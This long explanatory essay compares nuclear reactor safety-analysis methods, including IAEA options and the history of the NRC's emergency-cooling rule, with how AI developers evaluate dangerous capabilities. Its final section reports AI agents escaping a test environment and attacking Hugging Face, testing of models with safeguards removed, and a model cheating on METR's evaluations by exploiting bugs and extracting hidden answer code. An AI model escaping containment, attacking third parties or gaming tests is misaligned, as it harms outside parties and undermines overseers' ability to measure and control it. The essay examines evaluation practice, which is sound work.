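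The Pisa result differed mainly because of how that group divided the facility into volumes and how many experiments it used. According to a chapter of the same report, this method does not support a statement such as "95% probability of meeting the criterion". A margin under Option 3 is therefore not always a margin to a 95th percentile, and comparing two results requires checking what each analyst's upper value means.

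### What changes for the plant

These differences are all in the margin to the criterion, and the margin to failure stays the same. If the cladding in the invented accident fails at 1300 °C and the accident would produce a peak of 850 °C, the margin to failure is 450 °C whichever option the analyst uses.

| Calculation | From failure to the criterion | From the criterion to the result | From the result to the real peak | Margin to failure |
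|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | 10 | 340 | 450 |
| Option 2 | 100 | 210 | 140 | 450 |
| Option 3 | 100 | 222 | 128 | 450 |
| Option 4 | 100 | 350 | 0 | 450 |

Likewise, analysts learned from the best-judgment calculation that an accident in the System 80 reactor would probably be much milder than the licensing result suggested, but the 544-degree difference did not make the reactor any safer. The first column is also the same for every option, because the regulator sets the criterion.

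Mendizábal and Pelayo propose measuring the margin as the probability that the result stays below the limit if the accident happens. In the invented accident, the margin under Option 2 is 210 degrees whether the code error is 60 or 120 degrees. With an error of 60 degrees, the real peak has a chance of roughly 4 in a million of exceeding 1200 °C. With an error of 120 degrees, the chance is about 1 in 280, roughly a thousand times higher. The exact probabilities depend on the tails of the distribution, but a margin measured this way at least shrinks as the code's error grows.

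Changes to the plant itself do affect the margin to failure. In a project that began in 1995, the operator of the Loviisa plant in Finland raised the power of its reactors to 109% of the original value. According to a paper in the IAEA's 2003 report, engineers also adjusted the water volume and pressure in the hydroaccumulators, the tanks that inject water into the reactor when its pressure drops. Using conservative practice, the analysts calculated a lower cladding temperature for a large pipe break at the higher power than they had before. In the calculation, the cladding stayed well below 600 °C while the reactor vessel refilled.

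Some of the calculated improvement at Loviisa could also come from the more detailed model, but the paper attributes it mainly to the tanks, which change what would happen in an accident. The power increase raises the real peak, so anyone assessing the net effect on safety needs to separate the changes to the plant from the changes to the calculation.

### Choosing by the size of the margin

The IAEA's 2009 guide gives a rule of thumb for how much analysis an accident needs. If the margin to the criteria is large, a simple conservative analysis is enough. If the margin is smaller, a best-estimate analysis is "necessary to quantify the conservatism", according to the guide's introduction. A later paragraph says only that analysts may use the best-estimate approach when the margin is not very large. Neither passage gives a number for "large".

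The IAEA's 2003 report had already set out the same idea as a procedure. Analysts first do a conservative calculation of the most limiting events. If the result does not leave the required margin, they may repeat the analysis with a best-estimate code and quantified uncertainties. In the invented accident, an analyst who started with Option 1 and then moved to Option 3 would find 10 degrees of margin in the first analysis and 222 degrees in the second.

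With the limit at 1200 °C, Option 2 shows a margin of 210 degrees. For the accident to have a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the standard deviation of the code's error would have to be about 207 degrees, more than three times the assumed 60. An analyst can rule that out without knowing the error precisely. If the limit were 1000 °C, Option 2 would show a margin of 10 degrees, and a standard deviation of about 76 degrees would be enough to give the same 5% chance. Telling 60 from 76 requires careful comparison with experiments, which is most of the work of Option 3. The rule spares analysts that work for accidents whose results are hundreds of degrees below the limit.

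However, the rule relies on a conservative calculation to show whether the margin is large, and that calculation can miss a peak in the middle of an input's range, as in the earlier example of a small pipe break.

The right choice can also change during a plant's life. An accident that once had plenty of margin may need a more detailed analysis after the operator raises the power or keeps fuel in the reactor longer. In 2009 the IAEA asked for a comprehensive analysis of such changes and for special care when an operator planned several at once.

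Westinghouse, another US reactor manufacturer, had a similar experience with small pipe breaks. *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model*, by Frepoli and Ohkawa of Westinghouse (2011), explains that developers had applied statistical methods mainly to large breaks, which traditionally set the tighter limit on a plant's design, and had kept conservative Appendix K models for small ones. Operators then wanted more margin for higher power and flexibility, and attention turned from the peak temperature to how much of the cladding oxidises. Frepoli and Ohkawa write that, for some pressurized water reactors, conservative models of a small break could "artificially" bring the calculated oxidation close to its limit. In 2005 Westinghouse began extending its realistic code to breaks of every size.

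## Why did regulators accept mixed options?

Westinghouse could develop a realistic code for licensing because the NRC had rewritten its emergency-cooling rule in 1988. Before that, US law required analysts to use many pessimistic models for a loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC's papers show why its staff came to want realistic models, and what some staff thought could go wrong.

### The models that the law prescribed

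The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated US reactors before the NRC, adopted the emergency-cooling rule in January 1974 after a formal public hearing. One part of the rule set the limits, including the 2200 °F (1204 °C) limit on peak cladding temperature. Another part, Appendix K, told analysts how to calculate the values that they compared with those limits. Most of Appendix K is still in force. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, from the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes these requirements:

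| Part of the analysis | What Appendix K requires |
|---|---|
| Starting power | 102% of licensed power, with the highest local peak that the operating rules allow |
| Decay heat | 1.2 times the values in a draft standard from 1971 |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | the Baker-Just formula, with no shortage of steam |
| Emergency water injected while the reactor empties | subtract it from the water in the vessel until steam stops carrying it away |
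| Cladding that has overheated while the reactor empties | no return to efficient boiling during that phase |
| Core refilling slower than one inch (2.5 cm) per second | cooling by steam only |
| Emergency equipment | the most damaging single failure |

Appendix K covers the code, the inputs and the systems, so an analysis that follows it belongs to the IAEA's Option 1. But it lets analysts calculate friction in pipes realistically, and it only requires their formulas for heat transfer from overheated cladding to stay at or below the average of the measurements.

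In 1974 regulators had few experiments to rely on. A research summary filed with Minners (1985), *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*, a memo by an NRC branch chief, traces the concern about lost emergency water to early tests in Semiscale, a small, electrically heated facility where all the injected water left the vessel. NRC staff later attributed this to the facility's extremely small size and the timing of the injection.

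### A compromise within the law

In December 1978 the NRC asked for comments on a two-step revision. The first step would have made small changes without reducing the conservatism, and the second would have used the new research. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 interrupted the staff's work on the revision until July 1981. By then many companies and agencies had said they would not support a revision that required another long hearing.

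General Electric, which makes boiling water reactors, did not want to wait. In November 1983, the NRC staff told the commissioners in paper SECY-83-472 how they would handle such requests in the meantime. They could not waive Appendix K, because it was law, but the companies' methods also contained pessimistic assumptions that the law did not require. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, the staff would let companies relax all of those assumptions if they justified the changes with a statistical uncertainty analysis.

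The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert committee that advises the NRC, reviewed General Electric's method the next year. ACRS (1984) describes two calculations that start from the same realistic estimate of the peak temperature. In the first, the analyst adds a fixed amount, called the "Adder", to cover everything that Appendix K requires. The sum is the licensing result, which the analyst compares with the 1204 °C limit. In the second, the analyst instead adds an allowance for uncertainty, which gives a temperature that no more than 5% of such accidents would exceed. The NRC accepted the method only if the licensing result was always higher than this temperature.

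Write *B* for the realistic estimate, *K* for the Adder, *U* for the upper estimate from the uncertainty analysis and *C* for the limit. The method requires

$$U < B + K \le C.$$

Suppose the Adder is 200 degrees in the invented accident, which has a best estimate of 850 °C and a limit of 1200 °C. The licensing result is then 1050 °C. With a code error of 60 degrees, the 95th percentile is 978 °C and the method meets the first condition. If the code error doubles, the percentile rises to 1064 °C and the method fails the condition, although the licensing result is still 150 degrees below the limit. Doubling the code error would not change the Option 2 result.

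The committee supported General Electric's method and found that it met the letter and intent of the rule. It expected plants to save money through more flexible operation. It also saw a safety benefit, because the new method made it easier to understand how well the emergency cooling worked and how uncertain the calculated results were.

### Whether to put a number in the rule

While companies used the interim approach, the staff drafted a permanent change. The draft paper filed with Minners sets out five alternatives:

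- leave the rule alone
- make the small changes proposed in 1978
- replace selected models in Appendix K with newer ones
- allow realistic models, but lower the limits on temperature and oxidation
- allow realistic models with an evaluation of their uncertainty, and keep the limits

The staff recommended the last option, an uncertainty evaluation. Replacing selected models might have left too little conservatism to cover errors in the calculation, and the NRC would have had to amend the rule again as new results came in. Lowering the limits would have moved the conservatism from the calculation into the acceptance criterion. With an uncertainty evaluation, the allowance for error could shrink as calculations became more accurate. The main drawback the staff saw was that such a large change might increase the risk of a legal challenge.

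Minners supported the change but called the draft's treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw". The draft did not specify how companies should calculate the values they compared with the limits, or how conservative those values had to be. The staff would therefore have to judge applications case by case, which he found unacceptable. He wanted the staff to set the required degree of conservatism before the NRC issued the rule, preferably as a number.

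According to *Status of Rulemaking Activities* (Gillespie, 1985), the NRC's research and licensing offices met on 8 November 1985 to settle their technical differences. They agreed that the rule would require "a high degree of certainty" without specifying 95%. The accompanying discussion would mention 95%, and a separate regulatory guide would describe an acceptable way to reach it. At the end of December, different divisions of the licensing office were still making conflicting comments.

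Gillespie gives no reason for leaving out the number, but other NRC documents suggest two. When the agency published the final rule in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's official journal, it acknowledged that the calculations were too complex for anyone to determine the probability with full mathematical rigour. A legal requirement of 95% would have implied a precision that analysts could not deliver. The other likely reason is that a regulation is hard to change, while companies don't have to follow a regulatory guide if they can justify another method. Warren Lyon, an NRC reviewer whose comments accompany Gillespie's memo, made this argument about a proposal to put experimental data in the rule. He thought that specific data could make the rule obsolete and that such guidance belonged in a regulatory guide.

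The final rule requires "a high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. In the notice explaining the rule, the NRC said that the 95th percentile was adequate. This partly answered Minners's objection, because companies now knew what the staff would accept, although the rule itself did not require the 95th percentile.

Lyon also doubted that temperature was the right measure of conservatism. In a small pipe break, the cladding heats up only if the water level falls well below the top of the core. He compared this to a cliff and wanted to know how far the plant was from the edge. For a small break, this would mean looking at how much water covers the core and whether the level is falling. The 1988 rule kept the existing limits, and all three commenters who mentioned them supported keeping them.

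Commissioner Asselstine asked for public comments on whether the rule should require analysts to add an explicit amount of conservatism. Most commenters said the uncertainty evaluation already provided it. The NRC agreed, and said that adding more would defeat the purpose of a realistic evaluation.

Harold Lewis, a member of the advisory committee, raised a more basic problem just before the NRC adopted the rule. In his comments on the ACRS's *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46* (1988), he wrote that the NRC's method for estimating uncertainty confused uncertainty with a probability distribution and misused the term "confidence limits". He thought the staff needed professional statisticians, because the estimated uncertainty would determine how much conservatism analysts had to add. His concern was justified, because the NRC's notice mentions a 95th percentile but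 not the confidence level that a 95/95 statement also requires.

### What the 1988 rule required

Since October 1988, plant operators have had two ways to calculate how well emergency cooling works. They can use a realistic model of the accident and compare it with experiments. They must then identify the uncertainties in the method and inputs, estimate the uncertainty of the result, and allow for it when comparing the result with the limits. Alternatively, they can follow Appendix K without evaluating the uncertainty.

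At its advisory committee's request, the NRC sought comments on phasing out Appendix K. Of the 21 commenters who answered, 17 wanted to keep it indefinitely, mostly because it was known to be conservative. Some also thought it unfair to make operators pay for a new analysis that would bring them no benefit. The NRC agreed, reasoning that both Appendix K and the realistic method protected the public, and that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice between them had little effect on public risk.

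The first way is only partly realistic. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the regulatory guide that accompanied the rule, the NRC still expected analysts to find the most limiting starting conditions, base their equipment assumptions on the plant's operating rules and include a single failure. The IAEA classifies this approach as Option 3.

The guide also allowed some pessimism inside a best-estimate code. A formula should normally match the average of the measurements instead of bounding them. However, analysts could keep a simplified or conservative model if it hardly affected the result, if they could establish only an upper bound for its uncertainty, or if the application didn't need full realism. The overall calculation still had to be realistic, include the important phenomena and have errors that the analyst could bound. If analysts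 left out a phenomenon, they were to treat the omission as part of the uncertainty rather than add a deliberate bias for it.

The NRC also changed the rules for errors found in models. Operators had to report a change of more than 50 °F (28 °C) in the calculated peak temperature within 30 days, even if the corrected temperature was lower, because a large error in either direction made the agency doubt the whole model. For the same reason, operators had to add up the sizes of the errors regardless of direction. If one correction raised the peak by 22 °C and another lowered it by 19 °C, the net change would be only 3 °C, but the operator would have to report a total of 41 °C. Conservative errors can therefore count against a model, contrary to the attitude behind Appendix K.

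The research had found one optimistic part of the accepted models. The Dougall-Rohsenow formula, which Appendix K listed as acceptable, overestimated the cooling of the cladding under certain conditions. The NRC removed it from the list but let companies keep using it in models it had already approved, because those models were still very conservative overall, which compensated for the error. This permission ends when changes to a model lower its calculated peak cladding temperature by 28°C or more, since the operator might use the lower result to justify raising the reactor's power.

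### Why the regulators changed their minds

Regulators accepted mixed options mainly because of experimental evidence. By the mid-1980s the NRC had spent more than $700 million on emergency-cooling research, and it estimated that other US agencies, industry and foreign researchers had spent about as much. In the LOFT facility, a small nuclear reactor built for these experiments, researchers measured temperatures more than 600 °F (333 °C) below those calculated with Appendix K. The hot cladding had become wet again early in the simulated accident, which Appendix K does not allow analysts to assume.

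The research also let the staff measure how conservative the old models were, which they needed to know to decide how far to relax the rule. One commenter pointed out that full-scale tests of emergency water loss had not finished. The NRC replied that one full-scale test had already shown more margin than the small tests suggested, and that analysts had to allow for the remaining uncertainty in any case.

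There was less evidence for the uncertainty method itself. By 1988 the NRC had demonstrated it for the temperature peak that occurs while the reactor empties, but not for the later peak when the core refills. Some reviewers doubted that the staff could extend the method to the later peak, and the advisory committee expected this to be more difficult. The NRC went ahead, arguing that companies did not have to use its method. The doubts were reasonable, given how widely the groups in the Zion comparison disagreed about the later phase.

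The second reason was that pessimistic calculations can mislead the people who rely on them. Lyon's example was the accident at Three Mile Island, where conservative assumptions made a hydrogen bubble in the reactor look dangerous. He thought a realistic calculation would probably have shown no problem. He also worried that, because Appendix K makes analysts discard some of the injected water, a designer might choose a tank pressure that limits this loss in the calculation, even if another pressure would work better in a real accident. The NRC's guide said more generally that decisions about how reactors may operate are best based on realistic calculations.

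Money and staff time also mattered. Under the old rule, the staff treated a change of more than 20 °F (11 °C) in the calculated temperature as a reason for a new analysis, and many of these analyses did little for safety. The NRC complained that Appendix K diverted its own and the industry's resources to calculations based on assumptions known to be physically wrong. The staff expected the new rule to add little work, with three or four new models to review at about one staff-year each. Lyon thought this estimate was too optimistic.

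The new rule also gave operators more flexibility. Appendix K results limited how much power some plants could produce in the hottest part of the core, and therefore how efficiently they could use their fuel. Westinghouse said that most of its 47 operating plants were limited in this way. The NRC estimated that some plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. A plant that raised its power by 5% could save between $18 million and $127 million over time, in present value.

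Some of this flexibility could improve safety. If operators could allow a higher power peak in the middle of the core, they could reduce the number of neutrons hitting the reactor vessel's wall. This would make the vessel less likely to crack if cold water suddenly reached it. The advisory committee considered the safety advantages substantial and noted that the staff had removed any mention of them from the draft notice. In the published notice, the NRC listed possible positive and negative effects on safety and said the net effect would depend on the plant.

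### Spending the margin

The strongest objection was that operators would use the recovered margin to run their plants at higher power. In its own notice, the NRC acknowledged that a plant that raised its power would have less margin to the temperature limit than before, and that designers or operators might reduce the number or size of emergency pumps and test them less often. Lyon had asked in 1985 whether manufacturers would use the new rule to install much smaller pumps, which would leave operators with fewer ways of dealing with an unexpected accident. He complained that the staff had not considered new plants at all.

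Commissioner Asselstine asked whether the rule should forbid power increases until the NRC had resolved its open questions about severe accidents. More power means more radioactive material in the core, and so potentially a larger release if the core melts. The NRC decided against this. It expected equipment limits to keep increases in total power to about 5%, which would raise the radioactive material available for release by less than 5%, a negligible amount compared with the uncertainty in estimating a release. Other limits, such as the one that protects against a boiling crisis, would still apply, and the NRC would review each proposed power increase separately.

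One commenter argued that the rule was illegal because the NRC's only reason for it was to save money, and that large conservatisms were not a problem. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty, so it is appropriate to reduce them as the uncertainty falls. It said that keeping an unnecessary margin would use resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It added that the limits were still conservative and that analysts had to allow for uncertainty.

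This reply is convincing for the part of the margin that covered ignorance about large pipe breaks. But a large margin can also protect against problems nobody has thought of, which an uncertainty analysis can't measure, and the NRC did not answer this point directly. Its argument that large breaks are too rare to matter much is stronger, but their rarity equally reduces the benefits of calculating them more accurately. The argument also doesn't cover other accidents, which a plant must also survive at the higher power. For those, the NRC relied on its study of how a power increase would affect overall risk.

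The staff had also disagreed about whether the NRC should be saving companies money. Staff member Bob Colmar asked whether the industry should propose such changes itself, leaving the NRC to concentrate on improving safety. Minners disagreed because he expected the savings to go to electricity customers, who had only the government to speak for them. He also thought the NRC had some responsibility to correct a rule it knew was too conservative.

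### A 2% allowance without a recorded reason

Twelve years later, most US emergency-cooling analyses still followed Appendix K. The NRC then relaxed the appendix's requirement to assume a starting power of 102% of licensed power, and explained why in the notice *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000).

The extra 2% was meant to cover errors in measuring a reactor's power. Operators calculate the power from the heat that the plant's water carries away, and to do this they must measure the flow of water into the steam generators. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas had installed an ultrasonic flow meter that was more accurate than the usual instrument and obtained an exemption from the 102% rule. The NRC expected more requests like this, and amended Appendix K so that operators could assume less than 102%, but not less than 100%, if they showed that their measurement error was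 smaller.

The NRC searched the records of the 1973 hearing for the reason behind the 2% allowance and did not find one. The rule said that the allowance covered "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that it might also cover others. An earlier draft had mentioned only instrumentation error, and the NRC could not tell when or why the wording had changed. It concluded that measurement error was the only reason for the allowance. That is probably right, but the case shows how difficult it is to remove a conservative assumption safely when nobody has recorded its purpose.

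For example, if a reactor is licensed to produce 1000 megawatts of heat, the analyst simulates it at 1020. If the operator shows that the measurement error is only 0.6%, the same simulation covers a licensed power of about 1014 megawatts. The calculated peak temperature stays the same, but the reactor produces 1.4% more heat. The NRC expected each 1% of power to change the calculated peak by about 15 °F (8 °C), so the real peak might rise by roughly 12 °C. At the same rate, the 5% increase that the NRC discussed in 1988 would add about 40 °C, compared with hundreds of degrees of conservatism in Appendix K.

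Industry representatives suggested that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power made a plant safer overall. The NRC did not accept this, because operators who raised a plant's power might reduce its total safety margin, although probably only slightly. It considered a small, controlled reduction acceptable given the other conservatisms.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, also wanted operators whose measurement error was above 2% to be able to offset it with pessimism elsewhere in Appendix K. The NRC refused to let them apply Appendix K "piecemeal" and said that operators who wanted to balance uncertainties against each other should use the realistic method. The amendment itself changes one part of Appendix K, but replacing the 2% with a measured error leaves every other assumption in place. To offset an error with pessimism elsewhere, the analyst has to know how much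 pessimism each assumption adds, which an uncertainty analysis can estimate.

As of 13 August 2026, Appendix K still contains the 102% starting power, with the exception added in 2000, and the decay heat values from 1971. It still lets companies use the Dougall-Rohsenow formula in models the NRC approved before October 1988, under the same conditions.

### When "conservative" includes a realistic code

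The NRC had to change the law before analysts could stop using prescribed pessimistic models. The IAEA kept its design requirement, which calls for "conservative assumptions, models and input parameters", but interpreted "conservative" in its guide broadly enough to include Options 2 and 3. A good argument for this reading is that a regulator cares mainly about whether the final result is on the safe side, and a realistic code with sufficiently pessimistic inputs can produce such a result.

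This reading's weakness is that the word "models" in the requirement then adds very little. A country that copied the design requirement into its own law without the guide's explanation could end up in the NRC's position in 1983, when the staff accepted realistic models but the legal text seemed to rule them out. General Electric's Adder was one way to satisfy such a text.

The US rule is also narrower than the IAEA's guide in that it does not accept an Option 2 analysis on its own for a loss-of-coolant accident, the accident that US regulators have studied most. Option 2, which the IAEA describes as common for design basis accidents, uses a realistic code with pessimistic inputs but does not estimate the code's uncertainty. For a loss-of-coolant accident, the US rule requires either an uncertainty evaluation or prescribed models, and Option 2 includes neither.

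Practice varies in other countries too. Atucha-II's licence in Argentina was based on realistic analysis, while Loviisa's power increase in Finland used conservative calculations.

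## Which mixed choices can AI evaluators make?

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and compare the result with a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. Like reactor analysts, they can be pessimistic about some parts of the assessment and realistic about others. In nuclear safety, these combinations are numbered and have written conditions. AI developers mostly choose case by case, so readers have to work out from each document which parts were pessimistic.

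### Matching the parts

Several AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear practice, but mainly from its probabilistic side. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare five industries, including nuclear power, and argue that AI needs both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. The IAEA's options instead mix pessimism and realism within deterministic analysis. Touzet and colleagues describe deterministic analysis as a pessimistic pass-or-fail test without probabilities, which fits Options 1 and 2 but not Option 3.

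Nobody appears to have matched the IAEA's options part by part with an AI risk assessment, so the table below is a new analogy.

| Reactor analysis | AI risk assessment | Realistic choice | Conservative choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | the model of how harm occurs | estimate how much the AI helps with each step of an attack | assume that help with one hard step is enough for the whole attack |
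| Inputs | the AI's measured ability, the user's skill and number of attempts | a typical user making a typical number of attempts | a skilled, persistent user who gets the most out of the AI |
| Systems availability | the safeguards that the evaluator assumes will work | safeguards fail as often as they do in tests | safeguards fail completely |
| Acceptance criterion | the capability threshold | at the level where serious harm becomes likely | below that level |

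A harm model describes how harm occurs. In a harm model for a cyberattack, attackers might have to get into a network, reach the valuable computers and then steal or encrypt the data. The evaluator estimates how much the AI helps with each step. Safeguards include training the AI to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests with filters, and monitoring users' accounts.

Measured ability depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the AI's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or extra training. Too little effort makes the AI look weaker than it is. Errors in a reactor code can be conservative or optimistic, but errors from poor elicitation are usually optimistic.

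The comparison is weakest for the criterion. A reactor's limit applies to the result of the simulation, such as the cladding temperature, whereas most AI thresholds apply to the AI's ability, which is an input. The nuclear equivalent would be a limit on the reactor's starting power, with no calculation of the resulting temperature. Touzet and colleagues similarly write that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

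In many AI assessments, the developer therefore uses the harm model only once, to set the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes keeping a threat model for each area of risk and using it to set measurable thresholds. Any pessimism about how harm occurs is then built into the threshold, and a reader who sees only a test score cannot tell how pessimistic the harm model was.

### Testing without safeguards

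OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, both test versions of their models with safeguards removed. This can give a more accurate estimate of a model's ability, because an AI that refuses to answer a question about malware gets a low score even if it knows the answer. It can also help evaluators estimate how much harm the AI could do if every safeguard failed. The first purpose concerns the inputs, and only the second involves a conservative assumption about systems availability.

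METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had this kind of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026), which presumably lacked the usual guardrails.

The European Union also expects such access. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most severe risks, evaluation teams should get adequate access to the AI, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers should separately test how well their safeguards withstand attacks, such as prompts written to get around them.

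A developer can measure an AI's abilities without safeguards and still count on safeguards when deciding whether to release it. In its framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy an AI capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The decision to release depends on safeguards working, so testing without them does not make the whole assessment conservative.

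Giving no credit to any safeguard is also more pessimistic than the IAEA's Options 1 to 3, under which analysts still count on most of the safety equipment. A reactor analysis with no emergency cooling belongs to the most severe class of accidents, for which the IAEA prefers realistic methods. A closer AI equivalent of the single failure criterion would be to assume that the most valuable safeguard fails and the others work as measured.

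OpenAI moved partly in that direction after July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection meant to prevent or limit harm when one of them fails. The company says the incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated computer environments in which it trains and tests its models.

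OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages of development. During training, the company cannot fully rely on alignment, the AI's tendency to act as its developers intend, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As the AI gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. In the table's terms, the company is conservative about one safeguard and more realistic about others. It also tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

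This amounts to a mixture within the systems column, but the company does not describe a rule for choosing which layer to assume has failed. A reactor analyst has to find the failure that makes the result worst. An AI developer following that rule would have to estimate the risk several times, leaving out a different layer each time.

### Acting on preliminary evidence

Evaluators can also be pessimistic about an unclear test result. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI has to apply security controls when an AI reaches High in any area, and in the first two it also needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the AI to the public. OpenAI has applied the High safeguards to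 some models as a precaution, without firm evidence that they had reached that level.

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence about the higher level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face attack made the company's work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

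In a precautionary designation, the measured ability is the conservative part. The evaluator uses the unfavourable end of the range of plausible values, much as a reactor analyst with no temperature records assumes the warmest emergency water the rules permit. This approach saves time because the developer can add safeguards before finishing the tests that would determine the model's ability.

The High label alone shows little about the rest of the assessment. OpenAI might label an AI High as a precaution and then be optimistic about how well its filters work. The label also doesn't show how close the AI was to the threshold, because an AI far above it and one that might just reach it are both labeled High. If the company doesn't record that the label was a precaution, people may later read it as a measurement. The NRC had a similar problem when it could not find the purpose of its 2% power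 allowance in its own records.

### Three ways of scoring a cheat

An evaluator's scoring rule can matter more than the statistical uncertainty in the result. METR estimates an AI's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the AI extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

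| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| as a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| discarded the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| as a success | over 270 | none published |

When judging whether an AI is dangerous, the pessimistic estimate is the one that gives it more ability. METR's standard method is strict with the AI as a test-taker, but it gives the lowest of the three values, 11.3 hours, so it is the least conservative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a stronger model. By the highest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

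It makes sense to count a cheat as a failure, because an AI that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But finding and exploiting a bug is a skill that matters for cyberattacks, so an evaluator interested in programming ability and one interested in hacking could reasonably score the same attempt differently. Reactor analysts face a similar reversal with the pressure in the containment building.

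Discarding the attempts has two drawbacks. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the upper end of the confidence interval is almost 900 times the lower end. The discarded attempts are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the AI cheated mainly on tasks that it could not solve honestly, discarding those attempts would remove likely failures and raise the estimate.

The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other two estimates. It covers the uncertainty that remains after METR has decided how to score cheating, just as a 95/95 statement covers what remains after an analyst has chosen which equipment failure to assume. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often an AI cheats, so a different test setup might have changed all three estimates.

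METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is closest to Option 4, because METR used its best judgement and did not quantify the uncertainty of that conclusion. The conservative alternative would have been to use the 270 hours, but that is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

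METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it did not change any conclusion as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Combining experts' estimates

Some researchers have built AI risk models that resemble Option 3, with uncertain quantities represented as probability distributions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of the separate steps.

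They first estimated each factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two standard sets of hacking tests. The experts did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

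The team fitted distributions to these answers and sampled from them many times, as reactor analysts do with their inputs. In each run they took all the factors from one expert, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect high success rates, and mixing experts' answers would hide that connection.

The conservative assumption in Murray and colleagues' work is that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have either got around its safeguards or modified an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. This gives the developer of a closed model no credit for its safeguards, but it is close to realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

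Other parts of the analysis probably err on the optimistic side. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the real experts' estimates. For the increase in total risk, the real experts' estimates were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated results may be systematically too low.

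To save the experts' time, the team also did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Keeping those steps at their original values could understate the chance of success by up to 15% for one step and up to 39% for three, since 0.85<sup>3</sup> is about 0.61. Without a distribution, a reactor analyst would set each of these steps to 100%, the unfavourable end of its range.

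Murray and colleagues mainly report the mean risk and the range of the middle half of results, whereas a reactor analyst using Option 3 would report a high percentile. In the ransomware scenario, the mean from the human experts was above the middle half of results, so more than three quarters of the simulated results were below the mean and a few very bad ones pulled it up. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the study as a starting point for others to criticise.

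This work extended a smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one set of hacking tests to one factor. That paper cites the NRC's use of expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, a practice from probabilistic safety analysis.

### What the rules say about margins

Under the EU's code of practice, developers sort AI models into risk tiers, which they define mainly by ability. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

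- The source of the risk may change, for example because the AI becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the evaluators did not bring out the AI's full ability.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because users get around them.

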